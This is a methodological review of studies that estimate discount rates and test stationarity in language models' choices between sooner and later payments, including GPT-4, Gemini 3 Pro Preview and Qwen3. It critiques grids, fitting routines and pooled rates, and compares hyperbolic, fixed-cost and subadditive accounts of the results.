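Apesteguia and Ballester prefer a model in which the discount rate varies from one choice to the next. The chooser waits whenever the discount rate for that choice is below the offered interest rate, so the share of choices to wait at an offered rate of 5% equals the share of discount rates below 5%. Under this model, GPT-3.5's answers would mean that 22% of its discount rates were below 5%, 78% were above 200%, and almost none were in between, which is an implausible description of time preference.

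With ordinary human data, these two models give similar estimates. Apesteguia and Ballester fitted both to the choices of Andersen and colleagues' Danish participants, treating every krone as worth the same, and estimated rates of 27% and 26%. The difference between the models matters when choices respond weakly to the return, which is also when a researcher most needs to know that the estimate is unreliable.

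Limiting the search to a plausible range makes the output look better but doesn't fix the problem. Suppose a model chose the later payment 22% of the time at every sum. Fish and colleagues' routine, whose search stops at a rate of 20%, would return a rate at or near that limit and a reliability score of about 0.78. A reader would take the model to be moderately impatient and fairly consistent.

### GPT-4 and the edge of the grid

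GPT-4 chose the later option more often when the offered interest rate was higher, so its choices contain information about ρ that GPT-3.5's lack. It chose the later option only 16% of the time overall, less often than GPT-3.5, and would look like the worse candidate for estimating a rate if we had only that average. Estimating ρ requires knowing how a model's choices change with the interest rate, which the average doesn't show.

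Goli and Singh pooled GPT-4's answers into two groups of languages, according to how strongly the grammar marks the future tense. The 95% confidence interval for ρ was 171.5% to 194.8% for the weak-marking group, which includes German and Mandarin, and 194.8% to 221.0% for the strong-marking group, which includes English. These rates are far above human ones. When they asked GPT-4 in Danish about kroner, the estimate was 129%, nearly five times the 27% that Apesteguia and Ballester found for people in Denmark under the same assumption about the value of money.

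Both pooled estimates are close to 200%, the highest interest rate in the grid. The midpoint of the interval for the strong-marking group is about 208%. A chooser with that ρ would still take the sooner option more than half the time at the highest rate, so the fitted switching point lies outside the range of questions GPT-4 answered. The weak-marking group's switching point, about 183%, is inside the grid, but the grid leaves little room above it to check whether GPT-4 would keep choosing the later option more often as the return rose.

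When the switching point lies outside the grid, its estimate depends on the formula used to extrapolate. Suppose a model chooses to wait for one year 10% of the time at an interest rate of 100% and 20% of the time at 200%. If the log odds of waiting rise linearly with ln(1 + i), as in Goli and Singh's model, the curve reaches one half at 500%. If they rise linearly with i itself, it reaches one half at 371%. The two curves agree at 100% and 200%, and they never differ by more than two percentage points between 5% and 100%. If the share of choices to wait levels off at 30%, there is no switching point.

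GPT-4's estimates are much closer to the grid than this, so the likely error is smaller. But the published confidence intervals assume the formula is correct and account only for sampling error. They would be just as narrow if GPT-4's share of later choices stopped rising at 201%. Pooling also treats ten or twelve languages as a single chooser, although the estimates differed considerably between languages. I read the pooled results as evidence that GPT-4 needed a return of around 200% to wait, but I put little weight on the exact bounds.

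Better evidence requires a grid of interest rates that brackets the switching point, so that the model chooses the later payment clearly less than half the time at the lowest rate and clearly more than half the time at the highest. Rios-Sialer and colleagues show how much a wider range of rates can matter. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, a standard questionnaire of 27 choices about money. The best-fitting hyperbolic k was 0.0025 a day, and 89% of the answers were consistent with it. At that rate, $100 today is worth the same as $191 in a year.

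They then kept the sooner sum and the delay from each question and searched for the later sum, up to 20 times the sooner one, at which the model switched. Qwen3-4B switched in 26 of the 27 questions, but the median k was 0.018, about seven times the questionnaire's figure. At that rate, $100 today is worth the same as $757 in a year. The larger Qwen3-8B switched in only eight questions, so the other 19 have no switching point from which to calculate a rate.

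A search that ends without a switch can still give a bound. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues had Qwen3-4B explain its choice before answering, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week. If that answer came from hyperbolic discounting, k would be above 2.7 per day, over a thousand times the questionnaire's estimate. Reporting "above 2.7" is more accurate than using a formula to produce a single number, although the answer may not come from discounting.

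Finding a switching point also doesn't prove that a model's choices depend on the interest rate. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a binary search, which halves the remaining range after each answer and so assumes that there is only one switching point. A chooser who answers at random will nearly always appear to have one. In one search, Qwen3-4B, instructed to answer as a heroin user, chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, then switched to the later payment at $925. Its written reasoning favoured the $47 both times. Repeating every offer across the whole range takes more questions, but it shows whether the model chooses the later payment more often as the return rises.

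Goli and Singh's design had another limit, which a wider grid would not have removed. The sooner payment was always one month away, so they never moved both dates by the same amount, and their model had to assume stationarity. A longer gap between the payments also always put the later one further from the present. If GPT-4's choices depended on that distance rather than on the gap, the fitted ρ would include its effect. So although GPT-4 passed the test that GPT-3.5 failed, its choices don't show that the same rate would hold if the sooner payment were moved to another date.

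Goli and Singh concluded that eliciting preferences directly from language models could be misleading because the answers changed so much with the model, the language and a request to think step by step. In *New Research Provides Insights on How Generative AI Can Mimic Human Responses* (2024), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, Goli suggested using the models to generate hypotheses that researchers can test on people.

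## Do newer models respond consistently to the return on offer?

Other early models besides GPT-3.5 also failed to respond sensibly to the sums on offer. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) gave nine models a choice between $1,000 after a delay and an immediate sum of between nothing and $1,000. The delays ran from one month to 50 years. They asked each question 100 times and looked for the immediate sum at which the model was equally likely to choose either option, which they took as the present value of the $1,000.

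A model qualified for a fitted rate only if its present values fell steadily as the delay grew and it preferred some money to none, however long the wait. Three of the nine models qualified: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B failed because their present values did not fall steadily. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and the two larger Llama 2 models failed because they preferred $0 now to money in the future.

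Goli and Singh's data left open whether GPT-3.5 chose by date or just had a very high discount rate. The $0 answers help with this question because no discount rate makes $0 today worth more than $1,000 later, so choosing by date is the better explanation.

The models that passed the entry test varied in how well a hyperbolic function fit their present values. The function explained 99% of the variation for GPT-4, 97% for GPT-4 Turbo and 57% for Gemini 1.0 Pro.

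### Sixteen newer models

The largest test of later models is "Patience versus Impatience", part of the February 2026 version of *EconEvals*. Fish and colleagues ran it on 16 models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released between May 2024 and November 2025. They prompted each model to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later, and to explain its choice. The table shows the range of offers at each delay.

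| Delay | Later sum | Step | Offered interest rate (i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $100.10 to $105 | $0.10 | 1.2% to 80% |
| Six months | $100.50 to $115 | $0.50 | 1% to 32% |
| One year | $101 to $120 | $1 | 1% to 20% |
| Five years | $111 to $250 | $1 | 2.1% to 20% |

Fish and colleagues asked each model the resulting 240 questions 20 times each, swapping the order of the options in half of the repeats, for 4,800 answers per model. They compound interest continuously, so their rates are slightly lower than ρ as defined here. Their highest pooled estimate, 11.4%, corresponds to a ρ of 12.1%.

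Their routine fits a rate by finding the step from "always sooner" to "always later" that lies closest to the model's curve. The distance is the area between the step and the curve, divided by the width of the grid, and the reliability score is one minus that distance. For the pooled results, the routine averages the score over the four delays and keeps the single rate with the highest average.

Suppose that on the one-year questions a model never waits for $104 or less, waits half the time for $105 or $106, and always waits for $107 or more. The area between its curve and the best step is 1, and the grid is 19 dollars wide, so the score is 1 − 1/19, or about 0.95. Any step between $105 and $106 fits equally well, so the routine takes the median of the tied rates, about 5.4%.

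Fish and colleagues also tested whether the models could do the arithmetic. In separate trials, they told the model that the user wanted decisions consistent with a particular interest rate, from 1% to 20%, and offered sums close to the point where the right answer changes. With a rate of 5% and a one-month delay, the model should take $100 now over $100.40 but should wait for $100.50. The competency score is the share of right answers. Always choosing the earlier payment, or always the later one, would give a score of about one half. A high score shows that the model can apply a rate given in the prompt, but not that it has a rate of its own.

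The table gives pooled results for ten of the 16 models.

| Model | Fitted rate | Reliability | Competency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 5.5% | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.75 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.87 | 0.98 |
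| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | 0.88 | 0.97 |

The lowest competency score was 0.94, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Fourteen of the 16 fitted rates lie between 3.8% and 7.5%. These rates are far below the 170% to 220% that Goli and Singh estimated for GPT-4, but the two studies used different prompts and grids as well as different models, so the gap doesn't measure how much models have changed.

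Reliability ranged from 0.75 to 0.98 and tended to rise with release date, which accounted for about half of the variation between models (R² = 0.52). One exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which is among the newest models but scored well below Gemini 2.5 Pro. It required a much higher return at one month than at other delays, and the pooled score compares all four delays with a single rate.

Part of the trend may come from which offers the grid includes. Across the 16 models, the correlation between the fitted rate and the reliability score is −0.67, so the more patient models also tend to look more consistent. Patience can raise the score even if the model's answers are just as noisy. Suppose a chooser waits 27% of the time when the offer is two dollars below the switching point and 73% of the time when it is two dollars above. On the one-year questions, this chooser scores 0.86 if the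 switching point is $110 but 0.90 if it is $102, because the grid starts at $101 and leaves out most of the offers below $102 that would get noisy answers. This effect is too small to explain a rise from 0.75 to 0.98, but it could account for some of the smaller differences between models.

### What the reliability score can miss

A chooser who ignores the sums can still score well, because the closest step may lie at the end of the grid. The table shows the scores that the formula in Fish and colleagues' appendix gives four such choosers when the search stops at 20%, as the paper describes.

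| Chooser | Rate and score, one-year questions | Rate and score, all delays pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Waits exactly half the time | 10%, 0.50 | 10%, 0.50 |
| Waits 22% of the time | 19%, 0.78 | 20%, 0.64 |
| Never waits | 19%, 1.00 | 20%, 0.75 |
| Always waits | 0.5%, 1.00 | 0.5%, 1.00 |

For the chooser who waits exactly half the time, all the discount rates fit equally well, so the routine returns the median of its search range. The 0.78 for the chooser who waits 22% of the time comes from the step "always sooner", which is off by 0.22 at every sum.

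Pooling the delays can lower the score of a chooser who rarely or never waits, depending on where the search for a rate stops. A rate of 20% predicts that the chooser will accept anything above $101.68 in a month, and the one-month offers go up to $105. But the paper lists a one-month rate of 24.8% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so at least that search went past 20%. If the pooled search continued past 60%, the score would rise to 0.78 for the chooser who waits 22% of the time and to 1.00 for the one who never waits. Pooling does not lower the score of a model that always waits.

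The score alone can't separate these choosers from some of the real models. On the one-year questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.79, almost the same as the chooser who waits 22% of the time. But Gemini's fitted rate was 7.3%, which puts the step at $107.57, well inside the grid. If it had waited equally often for every sum, and less than half the time, the fit would have kept improving as the step moved up to the top of the grid. A best-fitting step inside the grid means that the model waited, on average, less than half the time for sums below the step and more than half the time for sums above it.

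The position of the step and the score together set a minimum for how much the model responded to the return. For Gemini 1.5 Pro at one year, the average share of later choices above the step must have exceeded the average share below it by more than 40 percentage points. For GPT-5, with a step at $104.81 and a score of 0.97, the difference must have been more than 80 points. The lowest score for any model at any delay was 0.68, for Claude 4.5 Haiku at five years, which implies a difference of more than 20 points.

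At one year, all 16 fitted rates were between 3.3% and 12%, so none of the models was choosing by date alone. I find this more convincing than the reliability scores.

A researcher could test more directly whether a model waits more often when the later sum is larger. They could adapt Goli and Singh's regression by replacing the gap between the sums with the logarithm of the later sum, then check that the coefficient is clearly above zero. For the chooser who waits 22% of the time whatever the later sum, the coefficient would be zero apart from sampling noise. The one-year questions alone provide 400 answers per model, enough to distinguish a flat curve from a rise of 40 points.

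It would also help to report the score of the best rule that ignores the sums. On GPT-5's one-year answers, always waiting would score about 0.8, because most of the offers were above the model's switching point. The fair comparison for GPT-5's 0.97 is therefore 0.8, since comparing it with a coin-tosser's 0.5 makes it look more impressive than it is.

Economists' standard test of rational choice has the same weakness. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023), who asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between two goods in four domains, including time. Its average consistency score was above 0.997 in every domain, higher than people's scores in similar experiments. The score measures how closely some utility function could account for the choices. Someone who spent the whole budget on the earlier payment at every price would get a perfect score, because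 a person who cares only about the earlier payment would choose that way. So a near-perfect score is compatible with Goli and Singh's finding that GPT-3.5 ignored the interest rate.

### Smaller models with a different grid

*Sparks of Rationality*, published a month before this version of *EconEvals*, found much less orderly choices. It tested the open-weight models Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) and Olmo 3 (7 billion). It ran both Qwen3 models with and without a "thinking" stage, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and used a thinking and a non-thinking version of Olmo 3.

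The study fitted the formula

log odds of waiting = b₀ + b₁ × delay + b₂ × premium,

where the premium is the percentage by which the later sum exceeds the sooner one. Anyone who discounts the future should need a larger premium for a longer delay. For most of the models, the fitted surface did not show this pattern. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, which showed it with and without thinking. Qwen3-4B, with thinking on, needed a smaller premium as the delay grew.

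The paper describes these surfaces as lacking the expected monotone structure, but the surfaces don't prove that the models ignored the return. With the delay fixed, the formula can only make the chance of waiting rise steadily, fall steadily or stay flat as the premium grows. A surface that slopes the wrong way may have the wrong sign only for delay. If Qwen3-4B was more likely to wait when the premium was larger, and also when the delay was longer, it violated the condition that sooner is better but still responded to the premium.

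The study's other plots give more reason to doubt that newer models respond consistently to the return. They show how often each model chose the later option against the premium per day of waiting. The trend was often weak and sometimes not monotone for Qwen3-4B and the thinking version of Olmo 3, but it was clearer for the Llama models. However, a model that responded to the premium but ignored the delay could also produce an erratic plot, because the premium per day depends on both.

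The two studies differ in at least four ways that could explain the disagreement: the grid, the fitting method, the prompt and the models.

The two grids of offers hardly overlap. Fish and colleagues offer returns of 1% to 80% a year, while most of those in *Sparks of Rationality* are far higher. For example, $12 in six weeks against $10 today is a yearly return of nearly 390%. Someone with a ρ of 5% would wait in every question except, at most, $54 today or $55 in 180 days. If GPT-5 applied the rate it showed in *EconEvals*, it would almost always wait, and a few stray answers would determine the slope of its fitted surface. The grid in *Sparks of Rationality* is therefore a poor test of a patient model. Fish and colleagues' grid is a poor test of a very impatient one, because a model that waited only for returns of 300% a year or more would be indistinguishable from one that never waits.

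The fitting methods also differ. Fish and colleagues can examine the response to the later sum at each delay, because they have between 20 and 140 sums to compare there. The first question set in *Sparks of Rationality* cycles seven delays through 14 sooner sums in each of three size groups, so each delay has about two sums per group. Its fitted surface therefore depends heavily on comparisons between questions that differ in both delay and premium. Fish and colleagues' method allows more flexibility in the shape of the curve, but it can't estimate a negative response. If a model chose the later sum less often as that sum grew, the method would still return the closest upward step, with a low score.

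The prompt in *Sparks of Rationality* tells the model to choose by "weighing the payoff of waiting against the time you must wait", and to answer with the option text only. Fish and colleagues ask for an explanation, which gives the model room to calculate a return. But the lack of that room can't fully account for the failures in *Sparks of Rationality*, because some of the thinking models it tested failed too.

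One of that study's transcripts shows how reasoning can go wrong. Qwen3-8B, the model with the most orderly time choices in the study, was asked to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. It concluded that waiting was better at any realistic interest rate, then went back and forth and answered that it was indifferent. It also equated 0.05% a day with 6% a year, when the true figure is about 20%.

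Larger models don't seem to need a separate thinking stage to respond consistently. Fish and colleagues ran the newer Claude models with extended thinking turned off, and Claude 4.5 Opus still scored 0.95. Choices about risk provide similar evidence. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments by producing a single token, which left no room for written reasoning. The models almost always rejected an investment that was worse in both return and risk, and they responded smoothly to gradual changes in either. But rejecting a clearly worse investment is easier than trading money against time, so this result doesn't apply directly to time discounting.

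The remaining explanation is the models themselves. The best evidence that they matter is in *Sparks of Rationality*, where Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B answered the same questions under the same prompt, and the same formula produced an orderly surface only for Qwen3-8B. Size can't be the only factor, since Llama 3.1 70B is almost nine times as large as Qwen3-8B and its pattern was less clear. Age can't be the only factor either, because Qwen3 and Olmo 3 both came out in 2025. I suspect that training and size explain most of the disagreement and the grid explains some of it, but no study has changed one of these factors at a time. A good first test would be to run Qwen3-4B on Fish and colleagues' questions, which would take little compute.

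Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a switching point for Qwen3-8B in only eight of their 27 questions, so even this model's good result may depend on which ones are used.

### Evidence from 2026 models

The newest model Fish and colleagues tested dates from November 2025. Rios-Sialer and colleagues included some later ones, such as GPT-5.4, in a test of 30 models published in June 2026. They asked the models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a sum from $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Some prompts also set a deadline, one to five years away, after which the money would no longer be useful, so only the $20,000 would arrive in time.

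GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models chose the $20,000 at least 95% of the time under these deadlines. Qwen3-4B chose the larger sum about half the time, even though it would arrive too late, and its answers depended largely on which option was presented first. The smaller Claude models appeared to follow a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines.

The gap between large and small models resembles the one between the results of *EconEvals* and *Sparks of Rationality*, and here all the models answered the same questions. But this test doesn't measure whether models respond to the return on offer. With a deadline of five years or less, the $20,000 is the right answer however large the other sum is, so a model could score 100% by comparing the dates and ignoring the money.

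## Is the estimated rate the same for every delay?

If a model's choices respond to the return offered, it has a switching point at each delay, and each switching point gives a rate. A single ρ describes the model only if those rates are the same. Researchers check this in two ways, which are easy to confuse.

### Two ways to change the dates

One test keeps the sooner payment immediate and lengthens the wait for the later one, so the chooser compares $100 now with a sum in one month, then in one year, then in five years. The other keeps the wait between the payments the same and moves both dates, so a choice between $100 now and $110 in a year becomes a choice between $100 in five years and $110 in six. Only the second test checks stationarity directly.

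According to Cheung, different departures from constant discounting require different tests. Researchers need to vary the length of the wait to detect the falling rate of a hyperbolic chooser, and to ask questions with and without a front-end delay to detect a premium on immediate money. Psychologists mostly vary the wait, sometimes up to 25 years, while economists mostly vary the front-end delay. Few studies of people vary both enough to compare the discount functions the two fields prefer.

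Equal rates in the lengthening test support stationarity only if we also assume that the model's choices are transitive and that its rate doesn't depend on the size of the payments. Suppose a model treats $100 now as equal to $110 in one year and to $121 in two years, which is 10% a year both times. If its choices are transitive, it must treat $110 in one year as equal to $121 in two, so the rate is still 10% when both payments are in the future. We need the second assumption to conclude that it also treats $100 in one year as equal to $110 in two, because those sums are smaller.

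Unequal rates are ambiguous for the same reason. They may arise because stationarity fails, because transitivity fails, or because the required return depends on the size of the sums.

### Would the chooser stick to the plan?

Neither test shows whether the chooser would still want the same option when the dates arrive. Halevy's *Time Consistency* (2015) tested both this and stationarity, using three switching points. Students first said how much they would need in one week to give up $100 today (A), and how much they would need in five weeks to give up $100 in four weeks (B). Four weeks later, they said how much they would need in one week to give up $100 that day (C).

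| Condition | Meaning | Switching points that must match |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | Moving both dates by the same amount leaves today's choice unchanged | A and B |
| Time invariance | The same question, with dates counted from the day of asking, gets the same answer on any day | A and C |
| Time consistency | The choice between two payments on fixed dates stays the same as those dates approach | B and C |

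Any two of these conditions imply the third. If A equals B and A also equals C, for instance, then B must equal C.

Of the 117 students in Halevy's main analysis, 41 met all three conditions. Another 25 met only stationarity. An experiment run on a single day would have found their choices consistent with stationarity, but they later changed their minds. Fifteen met only time consistency. Twelve fitted the usual account of changed minds, in which people's attitude to waiting doesn't depend on when they are asked but isn't stationary. Halevy suggests that some students' answers changed because they were short of cash on one of the two days.

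When a language model answers each question in a new conversation and the prompt doesn't mention the date, question C is identical to question A. The answers can differ only because of random sampling or because the developer has changed the model. Time invariance therefore holds by design, so a failure of stationarity implies a failure of time consistency. For example, suppose an assistant asked in January chooses a payment in March over one in February, but would choose an immediate payment over one a month away. If asked again in February in a new conversation, it would take the February payment.

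Giving today's date in the prompt makes the test of time invariance meaningful, because the model may answer differently in January and December. Leaving the January plan in the conversation would weaken the test, because the model could copy its earlier answer.

A failure of stationarity isn't necessarily a mistake. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes someone whose preferences about drinking wine on particular days violate stationarity, even though they never disagree with their future self. Similarly, a user whose rent is due next week might sensibly choose $100 now over $105 in a month, but $105 in thirteen months over $100 in twelve.

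### A hyperbolic curve for GPT-4o

The best-known evidence that language models discount hyperbolically comes from *Utility Engineering*, which used the lengthening test. Models chose between $1,000 immediately and 0.5 to 30 times that amount after a delay of one to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the probability of waiting and used it to find the model's indifference point.

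They then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic function to the discount curve implied by these points and compared the average errors. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the hyperbolic function fitted closely and the exponential one poorly. Across models, higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, went with a better hyperbolic fit and a worse exponential fit. The comparison left out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent discount curve.

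This is good evidence that GPT-4o's required yearly return fell as the wait grew. It is weaker evidence of hyperbolic discounting, because the hyperbolic function was compared only with an exponential one. A hyperbola would also fit better than an exponential function for a quasi-hyperbolic chooser who takes 20% off any delayed payment and then discounts at 5% a year, although neither would fit well. Because the $1,000 was always immediate, the experiment couldn't show whether moving both dates would change the choice.

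An error in the switching point also changes the estimated rate more when the delay is short. Suppose a model would accept $1,005 after a month, which implies a ρ of about 6%, but the fitted curve puts the switch at $1,050. The estimate becomes 80%. At five years, the same 4.5% error in the sum would add only about one percentage point. An upward error of similar proportion at every delay would therefore make a constant rate appear to fall as the delay grows.

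### Rates at four delays

Fish and colleagues also kept the sooner payment immediate, but they used smaller steps between offers and published a rate for each delay. The table shows seven of their 16 models. The rates in the table and in the worked examples that follow are continuously compounded, so 24.8% corresponds to a ρ of 28.1%.

| Model | One month | Six months | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
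| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 8.4% | 5.7% | 6.4% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview is the only one of the 16 models whose rate falls each time the delay gets longer. Nine models have their highest rate at one month, but 12 have a higher rate at five years than at one year. Hyperbolic discounting can't account for that increase, because a hyperbolic chooser's rate never rises with the delay.

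GPT-4o's rates don't look hyperbolic here either. A hyperbola that matches its 12.7% rate at one month predicts 12.4% at six months, 12.0% at one year and 9.9% at five years. The measured rate instead halved between one and six months, then barely changed. The two studies used different sums, offers and prompts, so the shape of GPT-4o's discounting may depend on the questions.

The apparent fall in GPT-5's rate may come entirely from the spacing of the offers. The one-month offers rise in steps of ten cents, and each step changes the annual rate by about 1.2 percentage points. A chooser with a constant ρ of 5%, or 4.9% compounded continuously, would refuse $100.40 and accept $100.50. Fish and colleagues' routine draws a straight line between neighbouring offers, so it would place the switch halfway, at $100.45, and give a rate of 5.4%, the same as GPT-5's.

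The spacing between offers can't explain the difference between Gemini 3 Pro Preview's one-month and five-year rates. Its one-month rate implies a switching point of $102.09 for a one-month delay, while its five-year rate would put that point at $100.75. The $1.34 gap is 13 times the distance between offers.

### Why might the rate fall?

Fish and colleagues suggest that a high one-month rate could reflect a cost of switching to the later payment. They give an example in which Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month, which it did in one of 20 trials. The reasons in its written explanation included the value of having cash at hand, the risk that the payer would default or the user would forget to collect, and the extra $5 being too small to justify waiting and keeping track of the payment. These reasons correspond to different models of discounting, and a written explanation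 doesn't establish which reason, if any, determined the choice.

A fixed cost is the simplest of these models. Suppose a chooser discounts at a constant 5% but also treats any delayed payment as $1 less valuable today, because waiting is a nuisance. To give up $100 now, they need a later payment worth $101 today, which is 101 × e^(0.05t) dollars after t years. That is $101.42 after one month, and the implied yearly rate is

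12 × ln(101.42/100) ≈ 16.9%.

After five years they need $129.69, which implies only 5.2%, because an extra dollar adds little to a yearly return over five years.

Benhabib, Bisin and Schotter (2010), in *Present-bias, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and fixed costs*, found that a fixed cost, averaging about $4, described people's choices much better than a quasi-hyperbolic penalty did. A fixed cost also helps explain why people seem more patient about larger sums. *Explaining the Fixed Cost Component of Discounting* points out that a proportional penalty can't produce that pattern, because it grows with the payment.

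A risk of non-payment can affect the estimated rate in the same way as a fixed cost. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) treats the chance of never collecting the reward as the most important source of discounting. If the chance of collecting falls by the same proportion each month, the risk raises the rate equally at every delay. But a one-off risk makes the rate fall as the delay gets longer. If a chooser thinks a promised payment has a 1% chance of never arriving, whatever the delay, the rates are almost the same as with the $1 cost.

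A different kind of explanation is subadditive discounting, in which people discount a period more when a researcher divides it into parts than when they consider it whole. *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?* (Read, 2001) reports three choice experiments with people that found strong evidence of this pattern, but no evidence that impatience declined as payments moved further away. *Subadditive versus hyperbolic discounting* (Read and Roelofsma) describes people as less patient per unit of time over shorter intervals, whenever those intervals occur.

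A subadditive chooser can therefore fail the lengthening test and still pass the test that moves both dates. The condition they break is transitivity.

The next table shows what each explanation predicts at the other delays when it is set to give 16.9% at one month. In the subadditive example, the total discount grows with the square root of the interval.

| Explanation | One month | Six months | One year | Five years |
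|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% rate and a $1 cost | 16.9% | 7.0% | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| Hyperbolic | 16.9% | 16.4% | 15.8% | 12.3% |
| Subadditive | 16.9% | 6.9% | 4.9% | 2.2% |

The sharp early drop in Gemini 3 Pro Preview's estimated rate looks more like the effect of a fixed cost than of hyperbolic discounting. A constant rate of 8.7% plus a fixed cost of $1.35 would match its results at one month and five years. This combination would give 11.4% at six months and 10.1% at one year, somewhat below the 12.4% and 12.0% that Fish and colleagues measured. A hyperbola that matches the one-month rate fits much worse, giving 23.6% at six months and 22.4% at one year.

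The size of the later payment may also affect the estimated rate, because it usually grows with the delay. Fish and colleagues' one-month offers stop at $105, while their five-year offers go up to $250. A model that discounts large sums less steeply than small ones, as people tend to, could have a lower five-year rate without violating stationarity.

Sums that grow with the date can also produce a false reversal when both dates move, meaning that the preference switches though the discount rate hasn't changed. Tannira and Bettencourt show this for a chooser with a constant discount rate and a reward that grows by the same amount each year. Suppose the reward grows by $20 a year and the rate is 5%. The chooser prefers $120 in six years to $100 in five, because the extra year adds 20%. But they prefer $500 in 25 years to $520 in 26, because by then another year adds only 4%. A test of stationarity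 therefore has to keep both sums the same when the dates move.

### Questions that separate the explanations

The lengthening test can't distinguish a fixed cost, a proportional penalty and a one-off risk without a few more questions, because all three can produce the same curve when the sooner payment is always $100. The table uses the example of a choice between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, where the model chooses to wait only if the return is at least 16.9% a year. It shows what each explanation predicts when the researcher changes one feature of that choice. The last column is a separate test over a full year.

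| Explanation | Move both dates a year later | Multiply both sums by ten | Guarantee the payments | Split a one-year wait in two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 cost for any delayed payment | 5% | 6.2% | 16.9% | Same total |
| Proportional penalty for any delay | 5% | 16.9% | 16.9% | Same total |
| One-off risk of about 1% | 5% | 16.9% | 5% | Same total |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 14.5% | 16.9% | 16.9% | Same total |
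| Subadditive discounting | 16.9% | 16.9% | 16.9% | Higher total in two steps |
| Less discounting of larger sums | 16.9% | Below 16.9% | 16.9% | Same total |

Postponing both dates by a year is the most informative change. A cost, penalty or risk that applies to every future payment then applies to both options and cancels out, so the estimated rate is the underlying 5%. The hyperbolic rate falls only a little at this level of discounting. The subadditive rate stays the same because the interval is still one month.

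To test the effect of splitting the wait, the researcher finds three switching points: the sum in six months that matches $100 now, the sum in twelve months that matches that six-month sum, and the sum in twelve months that matches $100 now directly. The researcher then compares the two twelve-month sums. The subadditive chooser in the table needs $105.01 when the wait is a single step but $107.16 when it is split in two.

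These predictions assume that only one explanation applies, but a model's choices could reflect several. A guarantee in the prompt might also make the payment sound easier to collect. The effects are also small in dollars. For $100, a one-month rate of 16.9% differs from 5% by a dollar, so the offers have to rise in steps of a few cents.

The wording of a front-end delay also needs checking. Mazyaki and colleagues report an exchange in which a model compared a payment in one week with 20 cents in four weeks. When asked why it had switched, the model called the one-week payment "immediate". If a model treats the earlier option as immediate whatever its date, adding a front-end delay won't remove a premium on immediate money. The researcher could check for this by comparing the model's choices under front-end delays of one week and one year.

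Neither *Utility Engineering* nor *EconEvals* moved both dates, so a constant rate in either study supports stationarity only indirectly. *Sparks of Rationality* combined pairs of sums with pairs of delays, but its fitted surfaces have only one axis for delay, so they can't separate the effect of a front-end delay from the effect of a longer wait.

### What a pooled rate leaves out

A fitting routine will combine several delays into one rate even when the rates for those delays differ. For Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Fish and colleagues' routine returned a pooled rate of 11.3%. At that rate, the model would wait one month for any amount above $100.95, but the rate for one-month delays alone gives a threshold of $102.09. At five years, the pooled rate's threshold is too high, at $175.94 compared with $156.83 from the five-year rate.

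The pooled rate mispredicts Gemini 3 Pro Preview's usual choice on about 32 of the 240 offers, based on a count of the offers between each pair of switching points. These include 11 of the 50 offers at one month and 19 of the 140 at five years. For GPT-5, whose rates are nearly equal across delays, the pooled rate of 4.9% mispredicts only two offers. A single rate therefore summarizes GPT-5's choices on these questions well, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview's poorly.

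The pooled rate also depends on which delays the researcher includes. If Gemini 3 Pro Preview switched cleanly at its fitted rate for each delay, Fish and colleagues' method would return 12.0% from all four delays, 12.4% from one month and six months, and 9.0% from one month and five years. The one-month questions have little influence because a one-percentage-point change in the yearly rate moves the predicted switch point by only eight cents, less than 2% of that grid's width. At five years, the same change moves it by about 6% of the five-year grid's width.

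The error can be much larger when a researcher studies only short waits and extrapolates. For the chooser with a 5% rate and a $1 cost, the rate estimated from a one-month wait is 16.9%. Applied to a five-year wait, that rate predicts that they will refuse anything below $233, but they would accept $130.

The switching points are still usable when the rates differ. A researcher can report a rate for each delay, along with the date of the sooner payment, and use each rate to predict choices with the same dates and similar sums. For Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the rate is 24.8% for a one-month wait from today. That rate may not apply to a one-month wait that starts next year, which nobody has measured.

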